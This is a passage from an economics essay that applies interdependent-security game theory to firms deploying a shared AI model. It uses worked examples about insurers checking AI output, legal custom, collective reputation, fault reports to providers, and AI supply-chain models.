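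Protection is almost worthless in the network of fifty because a protected firm is almost certain to suffer the same loss anyway, as the last column of the table shows. A real firm in that position would probably disconnect, which the model does not allow. Also, the chance of infection rises with the number of firms only if every firm can infect every other. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with an apartment building, where a serious fire usually damages the floor it starts on, the two floors above and the two below. A resident then has the same reason to install sprinklers whether the building has ten floors or fifty. Similarly, a deployer's risk from other firms depends on the number whose failures can reach it, which may be far smaller than the number that use the same model.

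Low probabilities are a more serious problem for the theory. If the chance of a loss through other firms is one in 10,000, the band with two equilibria runs only from 99.99 to 100. Kunreuther and Heal justify ignoring repeated disasters partly by saying that their probabilities are very low, but such low probabilities also nearly eliminate the coordination problem. If a firm's own failures are independent of those that reach it from others, the band is sizeable only when the risk from others is large.

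### Why it matters that a firm can fail only once

The result depends on the entry in the two-airline table for when neither airline screens. Kunreuther and Heal assume that two bombs do no more damage than one, so each airline expects to lose 280 in that case. If the losses added up, each would expect to lose 300. At a screening cost of 95, an airline that screened alone would still expect to lose 295, which is less than 300, so both airlines would screen.

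If losses are additive, a check saves a firm pL whatever the other firm does, so there are never two equilibria, whatever the check costs. The spillover remains, because an airline that doesn't screen still costs its neighbour 200. If screening costs between 100 and 300, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma.

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to other events that can happen only once, such as bankruptcy or being struck off a professional register for life. It lists three features that together can produce an equilibrium with too little protection: losses that are not additive, risks that depend on what others do, and an element of chance.

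Many losses fall between the two cases. If a second loss costs half as much as the first, a lone screener saves 90, and both equilibria exist when screening costs between 90 and 100. A second loss can also cost more than the first, perhaps because the firm has enough reserves to survive one loss but not two. If it costs twice as much, screening saves 120 when the other airline doesn't screen and 100 when it does. The choices are then strategic substitutes, and exactly one airline screens when screening costs between 100 and 120.

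Most of the damage from the insurers' date fault is additive. If Alder wrongly pays one claim because of Birch's summary and another because of its own, it loses money on both. Losses are not additive within a single file, because a claim can be wrongly paid only once, whichever firm's error caused it. But if outside errors affect 2% of files, this overlap lowers the value of Alder's own check by only about 2%.

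Some AI failures are more like losing a plane, in that they do most of their harm the first time. If somebody publishes a confidential customer database, a second leak does little further harm. If an AI tool erases a register that has no backup, another tool cannot erase it again. A firm also becomes insolvent or loses its licence only once, though a series of smaller errors may lead up to either. Damage to a firm's reputation is harder to classify, since the first scandal might do most of the harm, or customers might forgive one and leave after the second.

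### When a check also stops other firms' errors

Suppose the airlines' screening covered transferred bags too, as El Al's does. Screening would then save an airline 100 if the other airline screened, as before, but 280 if it didn't. At a cost of 95, both airlines would screen. At a cost of 150, exactly one would, and the other would rely on the first airline's screening.

Vaccination has this structure because a vaccine protects against infection from other people as well as from the environment. Heal and Kunreuther show that when two people face the same risks and costs, exactly one of them gets vaccinated if the cost falls within a certain range. The other free-rides because the remaining risk of infection is too small to justify the cost of the vaccine.

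Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, connect the two cases. They write α for the probability that a firm's own protection fails to stop a danger arriving from others. If r is the chance that such a danger arrives, protection saves the firm

pL + (1 − p − α)rL.

In the original airline model α is 1, and with a fully effective vaccine it is 0. A check saves a firm less as other firms become more dangerous only if α is greater than 1 − p. For the firms' choices to be complements, a check must therefore miss more than 90% of incoming failures when p is 0.1, and more than 99% when p is 0.01. If the airlines' screening caught half of the bombs in transferred bags, it would save an airline 180 when the other airline didn't screen and 100 when it did.

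So complementarity in this model is fragile, because it needs a check that works on a firm's own failures and is close to useless against everyone else's. According to *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012), security spending can reasonably be expected to reduce transferred risks in cybersecurity, as vaccination does in medicine. Heal and Kunreuther (2005) find the reverse shift in *The Vaccination Game*, where a vaccine that is not completely effective can turn vaccination from a game of substitutes into one of complements.

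The four ways of checking a claim summary differ in this respect. If Alder tests its own tool before launch, it learns nothing about any particular summary Birch sends later. If a handler checks the original documents before paying a claim, they can catch a wrong date from either firm. So when Birch is careless, Alder's review of files is worth more, but its test is worth no more and may be worth less. The airports that handled the Pan Am bag could have inspected it themselves. According to Heal and Kunreuther, each assumed that somebody had inspected it where the journey began. That is closer to free-riding than to believing that screening was pointless.

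Deliberate attackers choose their targets, so one defender's protection can increase the risk to others. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may try the house next door, which gives the neighbours more reason to install alarms. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that defenders who are only weakly connected can end up spending too much on security because each pushes the attacker towards the others. This effect matters only to deployers whose tools somebody is trying to exploit, since accidental errors such as a wrong date don't target the least protected insurer.

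### Unequal firms and tipping

When the two airlines' costs differ, both equilibria exist only if each airline's cost is between 80 and 100. An airline that can screen for 75 does so whatever the other does, and the other then screens if its cost is 95. If the costs are 75 and 110, only the cheaper airline screens. If they are 95 and 110, neither does, and persuading the first airline to start would not bring in the second. A few firms with cheap checks can therefore remove the equilibrium in which no firm checks, while firms with expensive checks can remove the one in which every firm does.

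Heal and Kunreuther call a group of firms a critical coalition if all the others start to screen once the group does, and minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. In their example, three airlines each divide the bags they pass on equally between the other two. Airlines 1 and 2 each pass on a bomb with probability 0.1, and airline 3 does so with probability 0.5. If no other airline screens, screening is worth 100 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 71.25 to airline 1, less than its cost of 85. The same is true for airline 2. If airline 3 starts to screen, the value to each rises to 95 (the paper prints 90) and both follow. Neither airline 1 nor airline 2 could start this, because if one screened, the value to the other would rise only to 75.

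The change can also happen in stages, which Heal and Kunreuther call a cascade. If airline 2's screening cost 97 instead of 85, airline 2 would not start screening just because airline 3 did. But airline 1 would, and airline 2 would then face no danger from others. That would raise the value of airline 2's own screening to 100, so it would screen too.

A critical coalition can be large. The following table shows how many of ten identical firms must screen or protect themselves before the rest gain by doing the same. It applies the formulas with the original values of p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000.

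| Cost of the check | Airlines | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 7 | 9 |
| 85 | 2 | 9 |
| 60 | 0 | 7 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A cheaper check therefore helps even if it still costs too much for one firm to act alone, because fewer firms have to move first. When a check costs 95, a regulator would have to persuade seven of the ten airlines, which is not much easier than persuading all ten.

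When firms differ, it also matters which ones are persuaded. Heal and Kunreuther show that if each firm spreads its risk evenly over the others, a minimal critical coalition consists of the firms that cause the most harm to the rest. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest to bring about.

Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, simulated this using real travel data. They used 35,362 flight reservations from one day in August 2002 to estimate how often passengers changed between 122 airlines, as a proxy for bag transfers. In the simulation, each airline gradually adjusted its spending on screening to lower its expected cost. The smaller airlines soon screened fully, while the thirteen largest stopped screening because they received so many bags from others. When Kearns and Ortiz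 forced the three largest to screen, all the others eventually did so too, whatever their starting point.

Kearns and Ortiz took only the transfer pattern in this simulation from data. They chose the risks and costs themselves, setting p at 1% and the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss. With those figures, an airline stops screening only if it has more than a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bag from another airline. The simulation shows that a few well-connected firms can have great influence under these conditions, but it isn't evidence that airlines ever faced them.

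An influential firm may also not want to move. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) describe a game in which ten players can each keep a safe payoff or take a risk whose payoff equals the number of others who take it. The safe payoff is 0.91 for the first player, 1.82 for the second and so on, up to 9.1 for the tenth. If the tenth player takes the risk, the others gain by following one after another until all ten receive 9. But the tenth player gave up 9.1 to get 9, so somebody would have to compensate it.

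Kunreuther and Heal also consider a tax on firms that do not screen. To remove the bad equilibrium, the tax must exceed the cost of screening minus the solo benefit. With a screening cost of 95, it must exceed 15 for two airlines and 13.3 for ten. In the ten-firm network, it must exceed 81.6. If the tax works, every firm screens and none pays it. A subsidy of the same size would affect firms' choices in the same way, but the government would have to pay it.

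The government need only tax one of the two airlines, because once that airline screens, the other gains by screening too. The government could even abolish the tax once both were screening, because neither would then want to stop. If screening cost 150, however, each airline would stop as soon as the tax ended, even though both would still be better off if both screened.

### When one deployer's failure reaches another

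In the airline model's terms, sharing an AI model gives Alder and Birch a similar p, but q remains zero as long as Birch's summaries stay inside the firm.

One firm's unchecked output can enter another's systems. Birch might send Alder an AI-written account of a collision, which Alder's tool summarises again. A broker's tool might write a description of a factory, and several insurers might use that description to set a price. In both cases the recipient can compare the text with the original documents, and most of the resulting losses are additive, so the airline model gives little reason to expect two equilibria.

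The situation is different if several firms' AI tools can change a system they all rely on. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, adapt an example from the computer scientist Michael Kearns in which the employees of a large organisation share a disk drive. Any one careless employee can let in an intruder who erases the drive, and employees who keep nothing valuable on it have little reason to be careful. If the insurers' tools could all edit a joint claims register, Alder could test its own tool thoroughly and still lose the register because of an error by Birch's tool. An insurer that rarely used the register would have the least reason to test its tool.

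Sharing a model can make this problem much worse. The airline model treats a firm's own failures and those that reach it from others as independent. But a faulty update to the shared AI model might cause Alder's and Birch's tools to damage the register on the same day. Alder's test is useful only when its own tool would have failed and Birch's would not. With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, the solo benefit is 80 if failures are independent. It falls to 50 if half of Alder's failures coincide with a failure at Birch that would have destroyed the register anyway. If all of them do, the benefit is zero, and no check is cheap enough for Alder to run alone.

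This holds even when failures are rare. Suppose each tool had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a register worth 100,000 to Alder. If Birch tested its tool, Alder's test would save Alder 100 on average. If Birch did not, Alder's test would save 99.9 if the tools failed independently and nothing if they always failed together. Common-cause errors can therefore create a coordination problem where there is almost none in the ordinary airline model. They do so only if the failure reaches other firms, those firms' own checks cannot stop it, and a second failure adds little to the damage. If each failure instead added its full loss, Alder's test would save 100 whatever Birch did.

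## What makes one firm's checking matter to another

Birch's checking can affect Alder through failures that spread from firm to firm, and also through courts, employers, regulators, customers and the model's provider. Even where a link makes checks complements and there are two equilibria, the firms need not prefer the one with more checking. In the low-checking equilibrium, a firm that checked alone would be worse off. If it gained nothing from other firms' checks, it would lose just as much when they all checked. So the low-checking equilibrium can be worse for the firms only if a firm that checks gains from the others' checks.

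### Legal custom

Negligence law lets people claim compensation when someone's carelessness harms them. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, a user of a pretrained AI system could be at fault for using it carelessly. Courts judge carelessness partly by what others in the trade do, so a firm that runs no tests looks normal if no other firm runs any.

An insurer that wrongly refuses a valid claim owes the money under its contract however careful it was. So suppose the three insurers also let the model advise customers after an accident, and it sometimes tells them that a flooded boiler is safe to switch on. A test costs Alder €10,000 and saves it €6,000 in its own costs. It also prevents injuries for which Alder would owe €20,000 on average if courts always found an insurer with an untested tool negligent. If they do so with probability φ, the test is worth

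6,000 + 20,000φ

euros to Alder, which is more than it costs if φ is above 20%.

If courts went by custom alone, φ would be 0 when nobody tested and 1 when everybody did. Alder's test would be worth €6,000 if its rivals skipped their tests and €26,000 if they ran them, so there would be two equilibria. If courts ignored custom, φ would not depend on whether Birch and Cedar tested, and this link between the firms would disappear.

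The insurers would prefer the equilibrium without tests, where each loses €6,000, to the one with tests, where each spends €10,000. Birch's test affects Alder only by making it look careless by comparison. Legal custom can therefore keep checking low, but it is the injured customers who lose, and the insurers would not want to coordinate on testing.

*The T. J. Hooper*, the classic case on industry custom, concerns a cheap precaution that most of a trade skipped. In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The appeal court, in an opinion by Hand (1932), held the tugs liable because they lacked working radio receivers, which would have given them a storm forecast in time to shelter. The crews had brought their own sets, but these were out of order.

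Whitney's teaching brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces Hand's reasoning. Hand noted that an adequate receiver was available "at small cost". He accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Under this reasoning, φ in the insurers' example would stay above zero even if nobody tested.

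The tug trade had no settled custom, so Hand did not need that principle to decide the case. One line had equipped its tugs with receivers, and the rest relied on their crews. He wrote that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. A single careful firm may therefore raise the liability of all its rivals. If Birch's test alone pushed φ above 20%, Alder and Cedar would follow, but Birch would still need its own reason to go first.

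Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported US decisions and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that noncompliance alone rarely makes a firm liable. They expect AI customs to carry less weight than most. Custom is persuasive because it reflects what a trade has learned over time, and a trade that has just started using a technology has learned little about it.

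Custom matters more in the professions. The law firm Clark Hill explains that US courts compare architects and engineers with their peers, but judge manufacturers by what was feasible at the time, whatever the industry's custom. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar deference to common practice in medical cases, and note that a licensing body can also discipline a careless doctor. Most people who build AI systems don't belong to such a profession, but many who use them do. A low φ is therefore most plausible where doctors, lawyers or engineers rely on an AI tool that their colleagues also leave unchecked.

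Even there, custom can change quickly. Hurwitz and Lu describe how doctors at first treated X-rays, which Röntgen demonstrated in 1895, as little more than a toy. US courts began to admit them as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only for their own protection.

In England, a group of lawyers and judges called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a statement on liability for AI harms in 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement leaves most such harms to existing contract and tort law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists inadequate testing and failing to verify outputs among the statement's examples of careless use. Neither example refers to what other firms do, but another, failing to adopt AI tools that have become standard professional practice, does depend on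 it. Custom may therefore be more likely to push professionals to use AI than to excuse them for not checking it.

US courts have no single federal standard of care for AI. Corporate Compliance Insights expects them to build one from industry practice, firms' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. All this suggests that φ is above zero when nobody checks, but it doesn't show how far above.

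### Shared blame

The person who decides whether to run a check may care more about their own career than about the firm's losses. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. They argued that this happens only if better managers receive more closely correlated information, which makes a manager who breaks ranks look less able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that managers in the same model may herd even without this correlation, except in degenerate cases.

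Suppose Alder's head of claims thinks an untested tool has a 10% chance of failing in public. The failure would do 100 of damage to the manager's career if Alder failed alone, but only 20 if Birch and Cedar failed too. Arranging a test takes effort and causes delay, which the manager counts as a loss of 5. If the rivals have tested, Alder's test avoids an expected loss of 10 for the manager. If they haven't, and the shared model makes all three tools fail together, it avoids an expected loss of only 2. There are two equilibria, one where all three firms test and one where none do. The managers prefer the second, where each expects to lose 2 rather than 5.

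The equilibrium without tests depends on the shared model. If the three tools failed independently, Birch and Cedar would both fail alongside Alder only 1% of the time. Alder's test would then be worth 9.9 to the manager even if neither rival tested, and that equilibrium would disappear.

Alder's owners lose the same amount from the failure whether or not other firms also fail, so they may want a test that their manager would rather skip. They can change the manager's incentive without any agreement between firms by judging the manager on whether the test took place. Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism also works best when managers can see what others have done. Managers can see when a rival launches a tool but usually can't see how it tested the tool, so they may feel more pressure to copy the timing of the launch than the amount of care taken in checking.

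### Rescue and leniency

Authorities may also treat firms more gently when many fail at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that choose whether to invest in the same industry. If one bank fails, the other can buy it. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well, so the regulator may prefer to rescue them. Expecting this, the banks may invest in the same industry so that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator could prevent this by ruling out a rescue, but once both had failed it would be tempted to rescue them anyway.

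In the model, a bank also gains from staying sound while others fail, because it can then buy a failed bank cheaply. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that a large bank therefore prefers to differ from a small one, while the small bank prefers to copy the large one because it couldn't afford to buy it. Similarly, if Alder could take over its rivals' customers after a scandal, its check would be worth most when they skipped theirs, so the firms' checks would be substitutes.

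*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that decide how much cash to hold against a crisis. The central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy and does some damage even if few banks need help. A cut is therefore worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble, so a bank can expect no help if it is the only one short of cash. If the benefit of saving all the banks outweighs the damage, there is an equilibrium in which they hold enough cash to survive unaided and another in which they hold none and rely on a rescue.

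The banks' choices are complements over only part of the range. When the others hold very little cash, a bank's best reply is to hold more than they do, but to hold less as they add to theirs. All the equilibria, however, lie in the range where a bank's best reply rises with the others' holdings. Farhi and Tirole note that the banks prefer the equilibrium with the lowest interest rate, which is the one with the largest rescue. Savers get lower returns as a result. As with legal custom, the firms prefer the careless equilibrium and outsiders are harmed by it.

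A regulator might suspend Alder for using a faulty tool if Birch and Cedar could insure its customers. If all three had the same fault, suspending them would leave many drivers without cover, so the regulator would probably give them time to repair it. Banks in these economic models have to arrange to fail together, but firms that share an AI model may do so without trying. The argument applies only to failures large enough to threaten an essential service, not to errors such as a wrong date in a few hundred claim files.

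Weak enforcement can have a similar effect without any rescue. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) describes a model of crime by Sah in which each offender is less likely to be caught when there are more offenders, because the budget for investigations barely grows with their number. A regulator with a fixed number of AI inspectors would catch a smaller share of the firms that skip required checks if more firms skipped them.

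### Collective reputation

Tirole models a group whose members share a reputation because outsiders see each member's past behaviour only imperfectly. Members would have no reason to protect the group's reputation if outsiders saw none of that behaviour, and outsiders would not need to judge a member by its group if they saw all of it. Tirole applies the model to corrupt officials and to workers who make a firm's products, but the members could also be firms that customers know mainly as "insurers".

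Suppose that 30% of deployers always check, 10% never do, and 60% check only if it is profitable. Checking costs a firm 5 a year more than it directly saves. Customers trust a firm only if they are at least 70% sure that it checks, and a trusted firm earns 20 a year more than an untrusted one. If a firm has skipped checks in the past, its customers discover this with probability x each year. Firms value profits a year away at 90% of the same profits today, and new firms with the same mix of types replace 5% of existing firms each year.

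In a trusted trade, a firm that stops checking saves 5 a year and, from the next year on, risks losing 20 with probability x. Checking therefore pays if

0.9 × 20 × x > 5,

which means that x must be above about 28%. At x = 40%, customers who have heard nothing bad about a firm are 94% sure that it checks if the 60% check, but only 41% sure if they don't. Neither state undermines itself. Where customers trust nobody, a clean record earns a firm nothing, so the 60% skip the check and the distrust is justified.

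| Customers' chance of discovering skipped checks (x) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 28% | Firms skip checks even if customers trust the trade |
| 28% to 86% | Trust and distrust can each last |
| Above 86% | Customers can tell firms apart well enough that general distrust cannot last |

When x is below 28%, the problem is free-riding, in which each firm benefits from the trade's reputation and leaves the others to maintain it. When x is between 28% and 86%, the firms can be in a true coordination failure, since each of the 60% earns 15 a year more in the trusted state than in the other. Free-riding may be the more common case for deployers, because a customer who receives a claim decision has little way to find out whether anybody tested the tool behind it.

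Escaping distrust can also be harder than in an ordinary coordination game. Tirole considers a shock that makes everybody who responds to incentives misbehave for one period. In the example with x at 40%, customers would then distrust even firms with clean records for the next twelve years, because so many older firms would have skipped checks and would keep skipping them. A new firm would have to pay for checks throughout that time before earning anything from them, so it skips them too, and the distrust never fades. If a regulator made checking profitable for only one year, firms would go back to skipping checks afterward.

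In the published version of *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) emphasises this dependence on history over the existence of several equilibria. The distinction matters in practice because firms in an ordinary low-checking equilibrium would be better off as soon as they all checked more, whereas customers would go on distrusting firms with a bad collective reputation for years after the same change.

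### Competition over speed and price

A firm that skips checks can answer customers sooner or charge them less, so firms are always tempted to skip. This advantage makes checks complements only if a firm loses fewer sales by checking when its rivals check too. If it loses more, checks are substitutes.

Suppose a broker asks all three insurers for quotes, and the business is worth €60,000 a year in total. Ignoring any effect on sales, reviewing the AI's quotes by hand saves an insurer €16,000 a year more than it costs, but it delays the replies. The broker either accepts the first quote to arrive or waits for two quotes and is equally likely to choose either one. Insurers that work at the same speed are equally likely to reply first. The table shows the sales Alder loses by reviewing its quotes.

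| Rivals that review quotes | Broker takes the first quote | Broker compares two quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 1 | €30,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €40,000 | €10,000 |

If the broker takes the first quote, no insurer reviews. Each would be €16,000 better off if all three did, but any of them could then gain €24,000 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the reviews are substitutes. If the broker compares two quotes, an insurer gains less from being the only fast one, and there are two equilibria: all three review, or none does. The review is worth far more than it costs, but an insurer that reviews alone loses so many sales that it ends up €4,000 worse off. If all three review, each is €16,000 better off than if none did, and none wants to stop.

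The condition also applies to checks that customers can see and value. Suppose customers worth €30,000 a year choose among insurers that can show a test of their tool, or among all three if none can. Testing brings Alder €20,000 in extra sales if neither rival tests, €15,000 if one does and €10,000 if both do, so tests are substitutes. If a test costs €12,000 more than it saves directly, two insurers run one and the third doesn't. The solo benefit is large but comes entirely from rivals' sales, as in Tsoy's model, where competing firms can invest more in safety than they would jointly choose.

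A large customer might instead insist on test results only if at least two insurers could supply them, to have a choice. Alder's test would then bring in nothing if neither rival tested, €5,000 if one did and €10,000 if both did. Tests would be complements, but the insurers would prefer that nobody tested, since they would share the same €30,000 whether all or none of them did.

### Reports to the provider

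Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have each found the date fault, and a fix by the provider is worth €16,000 to each of them. Writing a report costs €2,000. If the provider acts on a single report, the firms face the same free-riding problem as before, and the solo benefit is the full €16,000.

A provider with many faults to deal with may act only when several customers complain. If it needs two reports, Alder's report is worth nothing when neither rival reports, €16,000 when exactly one does, and nothing when both do, because the provider would fix the fault anyway. Reports are complements up to the threshold and substitutes beyond it. In one equilibrium nobody reports, and in three others two insurers report and the third free-rides.

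When reports are cheap, even a small chance that a rival will report can give Alder reason to report too. If Alder thinks that each rival will report with the same probability, reporting pays whenever that probability is between about 7% and 93%. If Alder also had to spend €8,000 on a test to find the fault, and the test had no other use, reporting would cost it €10,000 in all. Its chance of supplying the decisive second report is at most 50%, so its expected gain would be at most €8,000, and it would stay silent unless the insurers could agree on who reports.

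Higher thresholds make this worse. If a provider waits for five reports and each of fifty deployers reports at random with the same probability, one deployer's report is decisive at most about 20% of the time. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the fix is worth at least about five times as much to the deployer as the report costs. These thresholds are illustrative, not any provider's known policy.

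The law may also discourage reports. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability can deter developers of foundation models from investigating and disclosing risks. A provider worried about liability has less reason to invite reports. A deployer may also hesitate to report a fault, since a written report shows that it knew about the fault and could count against it if it kept using the tool.

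### How the links compare

None of the works discussed here measures how deployers respond to one another's checks. Legal writers have applied negligence law to AI, and Tsoy's model covers competition between firms that build on the same AI model. The arguments about blame, rescue and collective reputation come from research on other subjects.

| Link | Complements or substitutes | Solo benefit that survives | Would the firms gain if all checked? | Where it is plausible | Basis |
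|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal custom | Complements | Own savings, plus damages that courts would award even if nobody checked | No | AI tools in medicine, law and engineering | Case law; legal writing on AI |
| Shared blame | Complements | Little for the manager, all of it for the owners | Owners may, managers don't | Highly visible launches of customer services | Carried over from corporate investment and banking |
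| Rescue | Complements, or substitutes if survivors gain enough | Losses that no rescue would cover | No, if they can count on rescue | Payments and other essential services | Carried over from banking |
| Collective reputation | Free-riding if customers learn little; two lasting states if they learn more | Direct savings only, once customers distrust the trade | Yes | Claims decisions and advice that customers can't judge | Carried over from corruption and product quality |
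| Speed and price | Complements if checking costs fewer sales when rivals check; otherwise substitutes | Own savings minus lost sales | Yes, if the check pays for itself apart from sales | Instant quotes and automated replies | Worked example; no measurements for AI |
| Checks that win customers | Usually substitutes | Large | No, if sales only move between firms | Sales to businesses that ask for test results | Worked example; related AI model by Tsoy |
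| Provider acts on one report | Substitutes | The whole value of the fix | Yes, though one report is enough | Faults that are easy to reproduce | Worked example; not shown for AI |
| Provider needs several reports | Complements up to the threshold, then substitutes | None from the fix | Yes, though only the threshold number need report | Rare or minor faults | Worked example; not shown for AI |

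## Models of AI supply chains

Economists have also modelled AI supply chains directly. In most of their models, a deployer's best choice does not depend on what other deployers do, so there is a single equilibrium. Firms in that equilibrium may still do too little, and in some models they do too much.

### One provider and several competing firms

In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies at least two competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much extra training to do on its own data, and chooses how much to sell. Accidents cost a firm more when it sells more, and training makes them rarer.

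If the provider does n units of training and a firm does k, the firm's product has k + n^ρ units of effective training. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits a firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly training reduces that penalty. Let λ be the price of a unit of the firm's own training, and let A be the extra profit the firm makes when its cost per sale falls by one. The firm's best choice is then

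k* = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ), where kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Each firm has a target, kₘ, and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. The table shows this for a target of 100 and ρ = ½.

| Provider's training | What it is worth to each firm | Firm's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

As the provider puts in more effort, the firms put in less, until they do no training. More work by the provider makes the products safer only after that point.

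The formula leaves out other firms' training. This approximation holds if the AI model changes firms' costs only slightly. Tsoy's full profit formula implies that the firms' training choices are weak substitutes, because a rival with a safer chatbot takes some of a firm's sales, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from lowering its cost per sale. A firm does not have more reason to train because its rivals do in either version.

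Firms train more than would maximise the supply chain's joint profit because part of each firm's gain comes from taking rivals' sales. Suppose that β is 1 and that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). Two competing firms then each aim for about 15% more training than the joint optimum for two firms, and ten firms each aim for twice the joint optimum for ten. But each of the ten aims for a third less training than each of the two, because it has a smaller business to protect. More competition therefore doesn't always make products safer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes a similar effect, in which price competition can reduce what firms earn from better quality and so weaken their reason to fine-tune.

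The provider may train the model too little, because it pays for all of its own training but receives only part of the benefit through fees. With equal bargaining power, subscription fees and ρ = ½, it does a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit, provided that firms would still add their own training if the provider did the full amount. The firms make up the difference, so their products are no less safe, but each firm pays to repeat work the provider could have done once for all of them. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the firms would together be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

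Tsoy leaves out catastrophic errors and cost changes large enough to drive a rival out of the market. The main results assume identical firms. An appendix allows firms to differ, and each firm then has its own target, which still doesn't depend on how much its rivals train.

A bigger limitation for the insurers is that Tsoy models safety training, whose cost doesn't depend on how much a firm sells, whereas reviewing claim summaries adds a cost for every claim. If Tsoy's model used a cost per sale instead, each firm would choose the amount of review that minimized its total cost per sale. That amount would also be best for the industry, so there would be no excess effort. The result about competition therefore applies better to Alder's test before launch than to its handlers' file reviews.

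### When deployers bear only part of the harm

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, a firm decides how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. The firm pays for only part of the harm that unverified work causes. If B is its spending on verification, C(B) the cost and s(B) the share of work verified, its best choice satisfies

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L × s′(B).

Here L is the number of agents, τ measures how well their goals match human intentions, and ℓ is the part of the harm that the firm has to pay for. The left side is the cost of a little more verification, and the right side is what the firm saves by doing it.

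Suppose unverified work would do 100 of harm in total, and spending B verifies a share B/(1 + B) of it.

| Part of the harm the firm pays for | Spending on verification | Harm that remains | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For each value of ℓ, the firm has one best choice, whatever other firms spend. If the rest of the harm falls on other deployers rather than on the public, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

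Catalini and colleagues use the same expression, (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, for the hidden risk in the whole economy. If the firm's condition referred to that total, a deployer would verify nothing even if ℓ were 100%, because one deployer among a very large number cannot noticeably change the total. The condition, which they call a reduced form, makes sense only as a summary of the risk that a firm creates itself, so it can't show how one deployer responds to another. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, but it is between AI laboratories or countries that each want to stay ahead in capability.

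### What a second equilibrium would require

This model could have several equilibria only if part of a firm's condition depended on what other firms spend. It is enough for each firm to respond to average spending, even if no single firm can change it.

The share of the harm a firm pays for could depend on average spending on verification, as it does when courts judge a firm by what is customary. Suppose courts charge a firm for 1% of the harm if the typical firm spends less than 4 on verification, and for all of it otherwise. There are then two equilibria, one where every firm spends nothing and one where every firm spends 9. The firms again prefer the equilibrium with less checking, which costs each of them 1 rather than 19.

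Other firms' verification could also make a firm's own verification more effective, for instance through shared lists of known faults. Suppose a firm pays for 4% of the harm. If no other firm verifies, each unit it spends is only as effective as 0.2 units in the table above, so it spends nothing and its total cost is 4. If the others verify, each unit is as effective as 4, so the firm spends 0.75 and its total cost falls to 1.75. Both outcomes are equilibria and every firm prefers the second, so this is a true coordination failure. But if the provider used the same lists to fix the faults, each firm would have fewer faults to find, and the firms' checks might be substitutes instead.

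### Checks that customers cannot see

A deployer can also neglect checks because its customers can't observe them. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a competitive market of AI agents that buy answers from foundation models and resell them to users. Each reseller chooses a model and a price, and then decides in every period how much effort to put into verification. Customers see the model and the price but not the effort. A customer who gets a false answer leaves for good, so the reseller's only reason to verify is to keep the customer's future business. A reseller doesn't verify at all if that future business is worth nothing to it.

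In their numerical example, a reseller can spend 0.125 per period to cut the chance of a false answer from 20% to about 10%. By their formulas, this is worthwhile for the reseller only if the customer's future business is worth at least 1.31, which requires a profit of about 0.19 per period. Customers therefore have to pay about 0.31 extra to cover the check and this profit. If they could see the check, competition would bring its price down to its cost of 0.125, so they buy less verification when they can't see it.

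There is one equilibrium if the cost of verification rises steeply enough with effort. Verification effort increases with the share of customers for whom errors are very costly, as in law or medicine. In the example, while that share is below about 26%, resellers use a cheaper foundation model that gives false answers 20% of the time and make up for it with more verification. Above that share, they switch to a more expensive model that gives false answers 13% of the time. As in Tsoy's model, better work by the provider can replace work by the deployer.

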